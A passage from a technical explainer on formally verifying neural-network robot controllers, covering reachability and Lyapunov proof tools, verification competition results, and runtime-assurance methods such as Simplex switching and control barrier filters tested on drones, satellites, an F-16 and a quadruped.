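### Whether linear controllers escape

A linear controller on a linear plant has only one piece, so it avoids the difficulties that come from the network until a motor reaches its limit. If the controller asks for z and the limit is m, the motor delivers z clipped to the range from −m to m, and

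clipped z = max(0, z + m) − max(0, z − m) − m.

This is a ReLU network with two units. The balanced pole's controller, with z = −3θ − 2ω and a limit of 0.5, is therefore a small neural network. The humanoid's 17 motors need 34 units. Each motor is at its lower limit, at its upper limit or between the two, so there are at most 3¹⁷ patterns, or about 129 million. A computer could list them all, but it could never list 10¹⁵⁴ patterns.

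The undecidability also applies to clipped linear controllers. *The stability of saturated linear dynamical systems is undecidable* (Blondel, Bournez and colleagues, 2001) studies systems of the form x⁺ = σ(Ax), where A is a matrix and σ clips every entry to between −1 and 1. It proves that no algorithm can decide, for every matrix A, whether all starting states lead to the target. A clipped linear controller produces exactly this system on the trivial plant that Schilling and Zimmermann used, which returns each command as the next state.

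Here the state can't grow beyond ±1, so the proof stores a computer's memory in the digits of the state's values instead. That requires exact arithmetic, which no physical robot has. The last step of the proof also shows that clipped matrices and networks are closely related. Blondel and colleagues placed the layers of a network, with clipping in place of the ReLU, as blocks inside one large matrix, so that the clipped system computes one layer per time step.

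Clipping can also make a system take extremely long to settle. If a linear system with n states reaches exactly zero from every starting point, it does so within n steps. With clipping, for any computable formula, such as 2ⁿ, some systems with n states always reach zero but can take more steps than the formula gives.

As with networks, this result concerns all possible systems, and many individual ones are easy to check. The eigenvalues of A still determine local stability, and Blondel and colleagues showed that they also determine stability from every starting state when A is symmetric. Without symmetry, a program can still confirm that a stable system is stable by following the whole set of starting states until clipping no longer occurs, but it may never finish if the system isn't stable.

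The next table separates what the controller contributes from what the plant contributes.

| Difficulty | Linear controller with motor limits | ReLU network | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pieces | Up to 3 per motor, multiplied together | Up to 2ⁿ for n units | Controller |
| Behaviour over unlimited time | Undecidable in general | Undecidable in general | Either |
| Loose bounds | Algebra removes them on a linear plant while no motor is at its limit | Same, but only within one piece | Both |
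| Contact and simulator errors | Present | Present | Plant |
| Meaning of camera images | Needs a separate vision system | Present if the network reads images | Sensors |

The difficulty of the loop problem can come from the controller or the plant. Schilling and Zimmermann note that a sufficiently complicated plant makes the problem undecidable even without a controller. Neither theorem is therefore a reason to prefer a matrix to a network. The matrix still has the practical advantage that its gains stay constant until a motor reaches its limit.

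How much this advantage matters depends on the robot. On a walking robot, replacing the network with a matrix would remove most of the pieces but leave the footfalls, the 45 positions and velocities, and the errors in the simulator. A drone in free flight has far fewer state variables and its equations of motion are much better known, so the network accounts for more of the difficulty. A small network that reads an estimated state, like the one on Bahnam and colleagues' drone, is therefore a much better candidate for a proof than a large one that controls a humanoid.

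## Methods for verifying a neural controller

For small systems, engineers can avoid many of these difficulties with two kinds of proof. In a reachability proof, they track every state the robot could be in, step by step, and show that none is unsafe. A Lyapunov proof, like the one for the balanced pole, shows that the robot will return to its target from every state in a region. Reachability suits questions with a time limit, such as whether a drone stays clear of a wall for the next five seconds, while a Lyapunov function suits a robot that has to hold a posture indefinitely.

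A controller with a single ReLU is enough to show how both work. The plant is again x⁺ = x + u, and the controller is u = −0.5x − 0.3·max(0, x), which pushes harder on the positive side. Writing h for max(0, x), the closed loop is

x⁺ = 0.5x − 0.3h.

### Following a set of states

A reachability tool goes through these steps:

1. Enclose the starting states, here everything from −1 to 1, and write down the unsafe states.
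2. Push the enclosure through the network to get a set that contains every possible command.
3. Push states and commands together through the plant's equations to enclose the next states.
4. Compare this new set with the unsafe states. If they overlap, cut the starting set into pieces and run each piece separately.
5. If they don't overlap, repeat from step 2 until the time horizon ends.

If the tool bounds the two terms separately, 0.5x lies within ±0.5 and h lies between 0 and 1, so x⁺ lies between −0.8 and 0.5. The true range is −0.5 to 0.2. A better method traps the ReLU between two straight lines. For x between −1 and 1,

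αx ≤ max(0, x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.5,

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. With α = 1, the lower line gives x⁺ ≤ 0.2x, which is at most 0.2. The upper line gives x⁺ ≥ 0.35x − 0.15, which is at least −0.5. So the two lines recover the true range exactly, without treating the ReLU's on and off cases separately.

The verifier α,β-CROWN is built on this idea. It tunes the lines for all the units together by gradient ascent. In a large network, the gaps between the lines add up, so the bound may still be too loose. If it is, the tool splits the problem, for example into one case with a certain ReLU on and one with it off, and bounds each case again. This is called *branch and bound*.

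Other tools represent sets in a way that keeps the connection between state and command. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, uses *zonotopes*. A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. If x = ε, then −0.5x = −0.5ε, and the two add up to 0.5ε. Separate ranges would miss this cancellation. Each ReLU that could be either on or off adds a vector to cover the approximation error. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, uses *star sets*, which also allow linear inequalities between the multipliers. These inequalities let NNV cut a set exactly where a ReLU switches, but each cut can double the number of sets.

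For a real robot, the tool also has to approximate the plant. It typically linearises the equations around the current set, adds an interval that covers the error, and does the same for the motion between commands. The interval can also cover a bounded disturbance, such as a gust of wind.

Such a proof normally holds only up to the time horizon. It can extend to unlimited time if some later set fits inside the starting set, because all subsequent states then stay within the sets already computed. In the example this happens after one step, since the range from −0.5 to 0.2 lies inside −1 to 1.

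ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for tools that verify continuous and hybrid systems, has a category for neural controllers in closed loop. Its largest benchmarks are a quadrotor and an aeroplane with 12 states each, and the tools have to verify their behaviour over the first few seconds of flight.

### One pass is now much easier than the loop

Pushing a set through the network once, as in step 2, has become far easier since 2017. The annual VNN-COMP competition still uses the 186 problems on which Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex. They concern 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs, that compute turn advisories for aircraft to avoid collisions. The original running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools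 solved all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem. α,β-CROWN, which won the competition, also solved all 18 problems about an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

A network's size is therefore a poor guide to how hard a proof will be. The questions about the classifier concern changes to the pixels of one image, but a stability proof must cover a whole region of states and account for what the plant does next.

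Newer counts of linear pieces are also encouraging. In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) listed every piece of several networks within a bounded range of inputs. One network had eight inputs and two layers of 256 units, the hidden layout often used for the humanoid. It had 6.4 million pieces, far fewer than its 2⁵¹² conceivable on-off patterns, and their program listed them in under 16 minutes. A lunar-lander policy with eight inputs and two layers of 64 units had only 734. These counts cover the full eight-dimensional range, not just a path through it, but the humanoid has 348 inputs.

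VNN-COMP also has a benchmark that partly addresses the problem of camera images, using a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from a camera image. Its designers put a second network in front of the controller to generate the image from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The combined system therefore has four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. The verification tools check whether its command stays within a stated margin of a simple linear formula in each part of the state space. If it does, a reachability tool can use the formula in place of the network. In 2026 nine tools settled all 60 cases, proving 59 and refuting one. The proofs assume that the generator can produce every image the real camera would deliver, and only comparison with real images can support that assumption.

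A proof's reliability also depends on the program that produced it. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT (fourth place), one for α,β-CROWN, and none for Vibecheck (second place). Vibecheck's developers had built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, a report on the previous year's contest, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) found that, because of rounding, a counterexample could violate a property on one computer but not on another. In the long term, the organisers want every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

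### Training a controller with its Lyapunov function

The Lyapunov equation doesn't carry over to a neural controller, so researchers train a second network to act as the Lyapunov function V. The usual procedure is a loop:

1. Sample states from the region of interest.
2. Train V, and usually the controller too, to reduce a penalty for every sampled state where V is not positive or does not fall.
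3. Search the whole region for a state where one of these conditions fails.
4. If the search finds such a state, add it to the samples and train again.
5. If a complete search proves that no such state exists, stop.

Chang, Roohi and Gao introduced a penalty of this kind in *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019). Without its weights, it is

L = V(0)² + (1/N) Σ [max(0, −V(xᵢ)) + max(0, dV/dt(xᵢ))],

with the sum running over N sampled states. L is zero when V is zero at the target and no sampled state violates a condition. A low penalty proves nothing about the states between the samples, so the proof comes entirely from the fifth step.

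Most later work changed how the search is done. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) outlines the sequence. Early methods mostly used *SMT solvers*, general-purpose logic programs that can handle nonlinear equations. In 2021 Dai, Landry and colleagues trained ReLU controllers for plants that were themselves neural networks, and turned the search into a *mixed-integer program*, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. In 2023 Wu, Clark and colleagues extended this to plants described by ordinary nonlinear equations by bounding those equations, and used gradients to find bad states quickly during training. From 2024 the α,β-CROWN group replaced the integer program with bound propagation and branch and bound, which run on graphics processors.

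The one-ReLU controller shows how branch and bound proves that V = |x| falls. For x between 0.5 and 1, the next state lies between 0.1 and 0.2, so V falls from at least 0.5 to at most 0.2, and one calculation covers the whole interval. For x between −1 and −0.5, V is at least 0.5 before the step and at most 0.5 after it, so these bounds do not prove that V falls. Splitting the interval at −0.7 fixes this. V falls from at least 0.7 to at most 0.5 for states in the outer part, and from at least 0.5 to at most 0.35 for states in the inner part.

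However small the pieces are, one of them contains the target, where V can't fall because it is already zero. Most tools therefore leave out a small zone around the target. Yarbrough and colleagues list the zone's radius as about 0.1 (after rescaling) for the method of Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), 0.01 for the tool LyZNet, 0.0001 for FOSSIL and 0.000001 for their own. A proof with such a gap shows at best that the robot gets close to its target and stays nearby. An engineer can often close the gap by linearising the loop at the target and solving the Lyapunov equation, provided the resulting region covers the zone.

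In *certified training*, the optimiser works with whole boxes of states from the start. It penalises the worst failure that bound propagation can't rule out anywhere in a box, rather than the failures at sampled points. As training continues, it splits the boxes with the worst bounds. This favours a controller and a V that are easy to verify as well as correct. Zhouxing Shi, Haoyu Li and colleagues developed the method for stability proofs in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-Stable Neural Control* (2026), and a controller trained this way became a VNN-COMP benchmark.

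### A stability benchmark for drones

The LSNC-ReLU benchmark uses a quadrotor that moves only in a vertical plane. Its state has six variables, which are its two coordinates, its tilt and the rates of change of all three. In each of the 80 test cases, c₁ and c₂ are chosen at random, and the tool must determine whether the stability condition holds for every state x in the ring around the target where c₁ < V(x) < c₂. Each tool has less than half a minute per case.

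In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled all 80 cases, proving 68 and finding counterexamples in 12. Kaulen and colleagues list no result for any other tool that year. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both settled all 80, with the same split. NNV found nine of the counterexamples and PyRAT found eight, but neither proved any ring. The 68 proofs don't establish that the drone is stable from a given region, because that would require every ring from the target outwards to pass.

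The benchmark is much easier to verify than a real drone for two reasons. The competition's overview lists only 275 parameters for it. The plant is also a small ReLU network trained to approximate the quadrotor's equations, so that the tools don't have to handle sines and cosines. A proof about this network applies to the equations only if somebody bounds the network's approximation error.

A related benchmark, cersyve, tests proofs of safety instead of stability. Its certificate defines a set of states, and the tool must prove that every state in the set respects the safety limits and that the robot can't leave the set. The plants have two to six state variables, and the designers encoded their dynamics and controllers as networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. In 2025, only α,β-CROWN gave correct results for all 12 cases. A year later, NeuralSAT and Vibecheck also did.

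### Checking a ReLU Lyapunov function piece by piece

Tools such as α,β-CROWN bound V and the plant together, and the combined bounds loosen quickly over a large region. Yarbrough and colleagues separate the two. Their V is a ReLU network, so they first cut the region into the pieces on which V is linear. On each piece, V(x) = gᵀx + b with a fixed gradient g, and two checks remain:

- V must be positive. The lowest value of a linear function on a flat-sided piece is always at a corner, so the program only has to compute V at the corners.
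- V must fall. Its rate of change is g·f(x), where f is the right-hand side of the closed loop's equations. Since g is constant, f is the only nonlinear part left, and the program bounds it by branch and bound.

The target has to be at a corner where V's linear pieces meet, since a function that is linear all around a point can't have its minimum there. Yarbrough and colleagues ensure this by setting the constants in V's first layer to zero, so that all the layer's boundaries pass through the target. The method uses f itself rather than a linear approximation, and it is exact in the sense that it would settle every candidate V given unlimited time. But the problem remains co-NP-complete, so some candidates will take impractically long.

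The pieces are independent, so many processors can check them at once. Each failing piece also provides its own counterexample for the next round of training, whereas the other verifiers stop after finding one. In an early round for a three-state system without a controller, the program found 221 counterexamples in 12 seconds.

The table shows average times to train and prove V, with a limit of one hour. Yarbrough and colleagues kept the controller fixed in every case that had one.

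| System | States | Controller | FOSSIL | LyZNet | Li, Zhong and colleagues | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 2 layers of 6 | 703 s | 318 s | 595 s | 11 s |
| Two-link arm | 4 | 4 layers of 64 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | no usable proof | 3,194 s |
| Epidemic model | 10 | none | over 1 hour | not attempted | not attempted | 77 s |

The arm has two motorised joints, and the controller holds it straight out against gravity. The controller uses 256 smooth tanh units, so its nonlinearity is part of f. Late in training, when V was almost right, only one piece still contained a violation. Hyperlyve found it in 13 seconds, α,β-CROWN took 53 minutes, and Vibecheck ran out of time. Hyperlyve checked the finished V in 143 seconds, while neither of the other two finished within an hour.

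The region certified for the arm is smaller than the box that Yarbrough and colleagues describe as certified. The box contains every state in which each joint is within 22.5 degrees of its target and turns at up to 0.39 radians per second. An arm at the edge of the box and moving outwards leaves it immediately, whatever the controller does, and the proof doesn't cover what happens outside. The proof guarantees a return to the target only from states in the largest region V < c that fits inside the box, as with the ellipse for the balanced pole. FOSSIL's figures have the same limitation. LyZNet and the method of Li, Zhong and colleagues do certify regions of attraction, so the sizes of their regions aren't directly comparable with those reported for the arm and by FOSSIL.

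Hyperlyve also assumes that the closed loop's equations are known and smooth, with a single resting state. A motor reaching a hard torque limit or a foot hitting the floor breaks the smoothness assumption.

### Choosing the shape of V in advance

Ledesma Martin and Pauli make the proof easier by restricting V. In their best design, called a PLNet,

V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖²,

where G is a network built so that the distance between two outputs is always between μ and ν times the distance between the inputs. V is then zero at the target and positive everywhere else, whatever the training does. Only the fall of V still needs a proof.

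For this proof, they divide the region into boxes and write a mixed-integer program for each one. A ReLU that could be on or off, with input z between L and U, becomes

z = h − s, 0 ≤ h ≤ U·a, 0 ≤ s ≤ −L·(1 − a),

where a is 0 or 1. If a is 1, s must be zero, so h = z and the unit is on. If a is 0, h is zero and the unit is off. The solver looks for the largest rise in V anywhere in the box, with upper and lower linear bounds standing in for the plant's equations. If even that value is negative, V falls throughout the box.

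Their closed loop runs in steps of 0.05 seconds, so a robot can jump over the edge of the verified region without ever being on it. They therefore find c*, the lowest value of V in a band outside the region, wide enough to catch every possible jump. A robot that starts with V below c* can't land in the band, because V would have to rise. This gives a true region of attraction, apart from the small zone they leave out around the target. They then enlarge the verified region ring by ring, without retraining, until a ring fails verification.

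The experiments used a pendulum and a vehicle that follows a circular path, each with two states and a neural controller with 177 parameters. The table gives the average certified area over five seeds, in the units of the two states.

| Form of V | Pendulum, first region | Pendulum, after enlarging | Vehicle, first region | Vehicle, after enlarging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLNet | 132 | 821 | 13.6 | 24.2 |
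| Ordinary ReLU network | 40 | 194 | 9.8 | 16.0 |
| Quadratic, xᵀPx | 60 | 324 | 12.1 | 55.8 |

On the pendulum, the PLNet certifies about two and a half times as much area as a quadratic function. On the vehicle, the quadratic function ends up certifying more than twice as much area as the PLNet, and it certifies a larger area than the ordinary network throughout. A quadratic Lyapunov function is therefore worth trying first, even for a neural controller.

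Joint training from random starting weights often failed to converge, so Ledesma Martin and Pauli first trained the network to imitate an LQR controller, then let it depart from that controller. They don't compare the final region with one for the LQR controller, so their results can't show how much, if at all, the network improved on it.

The pendulum areas also need some caution, because the motor can supply about eight times the torque needed to hold the pole horizontal, which makes the task far easier than balancing with a weak motor. The enlarged region also includes speeds of up to about 28 radians per second. At that speed the pole turns by 80 degrees between two commands, but the model computes gravity only once per step, so the proof applies more closely to the model's step-by-step equations than to a real pendulum.

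### Replacing the network with quadratic constraints

A third method avoids both splitting and training V as a network. It replaces each ReLU with algebraic facts that are always true of it. If h = max(0, z), then

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) = 0.

In the one-ReLU example, z is x itself. With V = x², the change in V over one step is

(0.5x − 0.3h)² − x² = −0.75x² − 0.3xh + 0.09h².

If we forget how h depends on x, this can be positive, for instance when x = 0 and h = 1. But xh − h² is always zero for a real ReLU, so we can add any multiple of it without changing the value. Adding 0.3 times it gives

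−0.75x² − 0.21h²,

which is negative unless x is zero. That proves stability from every starting state without looking at the on and off cases separately.

For a larger network, a computer searches for a matrix P in V = xᵀPx and a multiplier for each constraint such that the final expression is never positive. For a fixed controller and a linear plant, this search is a *semidefinite program*, a convex problem that standard software solves without getting stuck in local optima.

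The method is weak because its constraints may allow behaviour that the network can't produce. Suppose a controller has units h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x) and commands u = −h₁ + h₂, which equals −x. With the plant x⁺ = 1.5x + u, the loop halves x at every step. But the equations h₁(h₁ − x) = 0 and h₂(h₂ + x) = 0 also allow both units to be off at once, and then x grows by half at every step. The proof fails until we add the constraint (h₁ − x)(h₂ + x) ≥ 0, which links the units and rules this case out. A network with 512 units has about 131,000 pairs that might need such a constraint, and semidefinite solvers slow down steeply as problems grow.

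If the plant's equations are polynomials, a similar program can search for a polynomial V of higher degree. This doesn't always work, even for simple plants. Yarbrough and colleagues use a well-known example,

dx/dt = −x + xy, dy/dt = −y,

which returns to zero from every starting state but has no polynomial Lyapunov function that covers all of them. If y starts at 10, x grows about 810-fold before it begins to shrink. This factor rises exponentially with the starting value of y, and no polynomial can keep up. On a bounded region, Yarbrough and colleagues' method found a suitable ReLU function in about 8 seconds.

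### How far the proofs are from a walking robot

The table compares recent stability proofs with three controllers from earlier sections. Only the racing drone and the Go2 are physical robots. The RANDPOL controller's network on the Go2 has at least 400 units, because Liu and colleagues' parameter count fits a last hidden layer of that size. The Go2 has 12 joints and a freely moving body, which gives it 18 positions and 18 velocities.

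| Closed loop | States | Size of controller | Contacts | Proof, and what it assumes about the plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum and vehicle, Ledesma Martin and Pauli | 2 | 177 parameters | None | Region of attraction; known equations in steps of 0.05 s |
| Two-link arm, Yarbrough and colleagues | 4 | 256 units | None | V falls throughout a box; known, smooth equations |
| Planar quadrotor, VNN-COMP | 6 | Under 275 parameters | None | 68 separate rings; a ReLU network in place of the equations |
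| Racing drone, Bahnam and colleagues | At least 12 | 192 units | None | Tests only |
| Go2 with RANDPOL | 36 | At least 400 units | Four feet | Tests only |
| Simulated humanoid | 45 | 512 units | Two feet, and the body in a fall | Tests only |

The networks differ less in size than one might expect. The arm's controller has more units than the racing drone's and half as many as the humanoid's. The number of states affects verification much more than network size does, because the number of boxes to check grows exponentially with the number of states. Ten states are manageable for some systems, such as the epidemic model, but that model has no controller.

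Contacts are a separate obstacle, because none of the models with a stability proof includes them. Faster verifiers alone won't remove this obstacle, because each footfall would still be uncertain.

With current tools, an engineer could reasonably attempt a stability proof for an arm with a few joints, or for a drone whose model leaves out some of its motion. For a walking robot, the realistic goal is to prove a property of a single pass through the network, such as a limit on the commanded torque while the sensor readings stay within a stated range. Such a proof needs no model of the ground, but it can't show that the robot won't fall.

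## Limiting what an unproven controller can do

If engineers can't prove that a network is safe, they can place a simpler component between it and the motors and prove that this component prevents the worst failures. They call this *runtime assurance*.

### Switching to a proven controller

In the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha described in 2001 according to Crenshaw (2008), the network normally controls the robot while a monitor checks the robot's state. A proven fallback controller, often linear, takes over before the robot reaches a state it can't recover from. The proof covers the monitor and the fallback, so the engineer can retrain the network without redoing the proof. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the fallback doesn't have to perform the network's task. For a racing drone, it might only need to brake and hover.

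Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built such a system for a physical pole hinged to the end of a motorised arm. The network has 769 parameters, and the fallback is a linear law, u = Ke, where e is the error in the four state variables. An optimiser found a large ellipsoid, xᵀPx < 1, from which the fallback returns the pole to upright. It serves the same purpose as the ellipse certified earlier for the balanced pole. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor applies three rules:

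1. If xᵀPx reaches 1, switch to the fallback.
2. If the network's command arrives late, also switch to the fallback.
3. Return control to the network only when xᵀPx is below 0.1.

The wide gap between 0.1 and 1 prevents rapid switching, which could itself destabilise the pole. The network runs on a separate virtual computer, so a software crash or cyberattack there doesn't disable the monitor. When a strong push led the network to drive the pole towards instability, the fallback steadied the pole and the network then resumed control.

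If the model is right and the monitor switches in time, the robot is guaranteed to stay in the recoverable region whatever the network commands, but not to finish the task.

### When to switch

Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that, under their first rule, the network keeps control until the next check and may have pushed the pole too far by then. The monitor should therefore test a prediction of the next state. They left this test out because their ellipsoid is much smaller than the true recoverable region, and the problem never occurred in their experiments.

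The balanced pole with a torque limit of 0.5 is beyond recovery once s = θ + ω passes 0.5, which lets us calculate how early the monitor must switch. If the network pushes the wrong way at full torque, s grows at the rate s + 0.5. For the pole to be recoverable after a delay T, s must therefore start below

e^(−T) − 0.5.

The table converts this to a one-metre pole, using the linear model.

| Delay before the fallback acts | Latest s at which to switch | Equivalent lean at rest |
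|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 29° |
| 16 ms | 0.45 | 26° |
| 100 ms | 0.23 | 13° |
| 200 ms | 0.03 | 2° |

With a delay of 200 milliseconds, the network could hardly ever be in control. Delay matters in aircraft too. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes an F-16 that fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds after its pilot passed out. At that rate, an aircraft loses more than 900 feet for each second of delay.

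Switching too early is safe but leaves the network unused when it could safely run. The pole's certified ellipse reaches a lean of only 7 degrees at rest, so a monitor based on it would switch in many harmless states. If the engineer chose the network because it recovers well from hard pushes, the robot would lose that ability when it needed it. *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, by Yang, Islam and colleagues, describes a more precise monitor, which computes the states the robot could reach in the next short interval and switches only if some of them might lie outside the recoverable region.

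### Changing the command as little as possible

A *control barrier function* makes it possible to correct the network's command instead of replacing it. The engineer chooses a function h that is zero or more in every safe state and negative in unsafe ones. A filter then allows only commands for which

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive number. Far from the limit, h may fall quickly. Close to the limit it may fall only slowly, and at the limit it may not fall at all. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives the general definition, in which any suitable increasing function of h can replace αh. For h to qualify, a command that satisfies the condition must exist in every safe state.

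Suppose a robot moves along a line, its speed is the command (x' = u), and it must not pass x = 1. With h = 1 − x and α = 2, the rule becomes

u ≤ 2(1 − x).

If the network commands a speed of 1, the filter changes nothing until x = 0.5. At x = 0.9 it cuts the speed to 0.2. The remaining distance shrinks in proportion to e^(−2t), so the robot approaches the limit without crossing it. If the network commands motion away from the limit, the filter doesn't interfere.

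When a robot has several motors and limits, a small quadratic program finds the permitted command closest to the network's. A robot that starts with h ≥ 0 is guaranteed to keep h ≥ 0 if the model is right and the program always has a solution.

That second condition can fail, because most robots command a force or an acceleration and can't change speed at once. The engineer then has to apply the rule twice. In the example, the filter keeps the speed v below 2(1 − x) and also limits how fast v may approach that bound, which gives

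a ≤ 4(1 − x) − 4v.

At x = 0.5 and v = 1, the rule requires the robot to brake at 2 or more. If the robot can brake only at 1.5, no command satisfies the rule, although the robot could still stop at x = 0.83. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) reports the same failure for a quadrotor with too little acceleration, and finds that the filter must intervene more often and more strongly when the quadrotor flies faster.

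A *backup* barrier function takes such limits into account by simulating a fallback manoeuvre from the current state. Its value h is the smallest safety margin along the simulated path, including the margin for ending in a state where the robot can remain safe. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, use this value to blend the two commands:

u = (1 − λ)·u_requested + λ·u_backup, with λ = e^(−βh) for h ≥ 0.

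When the robot is far from danger, λ is close to zero and the requested command passes through almost unchanged. At h = 0, the backup controller has full control. The constant β sets how close to the limit the blending begins.

Some researchers use the filter only during training. In *CBF-RL* (2025), a humanoid learned to climb stairs with its commands filtered and extra reward for safe behaviour, then climbed without the filter. This avoids computing corrections on the robot but gives up the guarantee, because nothing then stops an unsafe command.

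### Letting the network make only small corrections

The engineer can also let a proven controller do most of the work and allow the network to add a small correction, called a *residual*. For the balanced pole, the command becomes u = −3θ − 2ω + r, where software clips the network's output r to a fixed range. The Lyapunov function V found earlier now changes at the rate

dV/dt = −(θ² + ω²) + (0.5θ + 0.75ω)r.

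The last term is at most 0.9|r| times √(θ² + ω²), the state's distance from upright. So if r stays within ±0.1, a fifth of the motor's limit, V falls whenever that distance is more than about 0.09. If V starts below 0.012, it stays below 0.012, and the pole never leans by more than about 6 degrees, whatever the network outputs. The total command also stays within the motor's limit. This proof fails if the correction can exceed about 0.105, because the region where the motor has torque to spare becomes too small.

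*Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation* (2026) computes such a limit for a robot arm. The limit varies with the arm's state and is set for the worst case, in which the network's correction adds to a disturbance instead of cancelling it.

The method guarantees that the robot stays near its target, but it prevents the network from making any movement that needs a larger correction than the limit allows, such as an emergency swerve. It also needs a base controller with a proof, which a walking robot usually lacks.

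### Limiting the network's sensitivity

A network has a *Lipschitz bound* L if changing its observation never changes its command by more than L times as much.

Such a bound can strengthen the proof for the pole. Suppose the network's correction r is zero when the pole is upright and still, and has a Lipschitz bound L. Then |r| is at most L times the distance from upright, and V falls everywhere in the linear model if L is below 1.1. The pole then returns to upright instead of just staying near it, as long as the motor doesn't reach its limit. *Stability-certified reinforcement learning* (2018) develops this idea for more general systems, using semidefinite programs to find how sensitive a policy may be before the stability proof fails.

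Low sensitivity alone doesn't make a controller safe. If a network with L below 1 had to balance the pole without the linear controller, the pole would fall, because gravity's torque would grow faster than the network's command.

How the designer imposes the limit also matters. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (2024) builds the bound into the network's layers, so training can't break it, but tests the method only on a pendulum and the video game Pong. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) notes that designers of humanoid controllers often use a training penalty instead, similar to the one Xie and colleagues used to reduce jitter. A penalty reduces sensitivity in the states the robot meets during training but guarantees nothing about other states.

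### Tests in flight, in orbit and on four legs

Singletary and colleagues tested their blended filter on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, in September 2024. A human pilot took the place of the unproven controller and tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn. The filter modelled the aircraft as a point mass with eight state variables.

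Two satellites have flown with neural controllers. One was InnoCube, a small satellite that a network turned by commanding its reaction wheels (*LeLaR*, 2025). A rule-based "Safety Cage" guarded against faults such as spinning faster than 20 degrees per second, which could overstress the satellite's flexible parts. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (Lu et al., 2026) reports that the network pointed the satellite to within 1 degree per axis in all seven trials, while the onboard PD controller did so in three. The PD controller served only as a reference, so this was not a controlled comparison.

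Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues flew a network that chose pointing directions for another small satellite (*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, 2026). The satellite's sensor had to stay within 30 degrees of a target direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. When the Sun came too close to the target, the network itself turned the sensor away. A separate statistical model, using the network's internal signals, had predicted this loss of pointing about 350 seconds earlier.

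*Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) filtered the footsteps of a learned walking policy on a Unitree Go2. The filter simulates the next five footsteps and, if it predicts a collision, searches for safer places to step. The table compares these tests with a quadrotor flight from *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025), in which a filter corrected a simple command to fly forward.

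| Robot | Interventions | Limits broken | Performance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16, Singletary and colleagues | Gradual, across 14 test points | g-force, by fractions of a g | Filter acted well before the altitude floor; aircraft bobbed up and down near the altitude limits |
| Satellite, Hobbs and colleagues | Guardrail results left to a later paper | None for the Sun | Missed the pointing requirement from about 1,250 seconds |
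| Quadrotor, *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* | Many short ones | h slightly below zero at times | Departed from the requested velocity; hovered at a dead end |
| Go2, Shirwatkar and colleagues | Redirected footsteps; no total given | About 30 time steps of contact per simulated run; all physical runs completed | Small changes to planned footsteps |

The F-16 result is the strongest evidence that a filter can restrain an uncooperative controller on a full-size machine. However, a pilot pushes against the limits differently from a faulty network, which might switch between extreme commands many times a second.

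Shirwatkar and colleagues claim no formal guarantee, and their filter requires the positions of all obstacles. Their simulations also show that more planning can make a robot less safe. When they raised the number of search rounds from three to six, the plans from one version of the filter had 6.5 predicted violations instead of 9.1. But planning took 639 milliseconds instead of 259, and actual contacts rose from 29 to 46 because the robot had moved on before the new plan was ready.

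### When the model or the sensors are wrong

The main objection to runtime assurance is that the model, the state estimate and the fallback must be verified instead of the controller, and any of these can fail. The robot on a line can pass its limit at x = 1 even when the filter works exactly as designed. If the robot moves 0.1 faster than commanded, the rule u ≤ 2(1 − x) lets it drift to x = 1.05. If its position sensor reads 0.1 too low, it stops at x = 1.1.

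The F-16 violated its g-force limits because its real actuators had more complicated behavior than the simple lag in the filter's model. A safety margin can absorb such modeling errors. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) checks the barrier condition on the model and requires h to exceed its usual bound by an amount c, which must cover the mismatch with the real system. The engineer has to estimate c from data, and a larger c makes the filter intervene earlier.

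The model also includes other moving objects. In *LEAP-CBF* (2026), a physical Go2 had to avoid a small drone that sometimes turned towards it. A filter designed with an established reachability method failed to prevent a collision when the drone turned into the robot's path. The paper's own filter, which allows for worst-case disturbances, prevented that collision.

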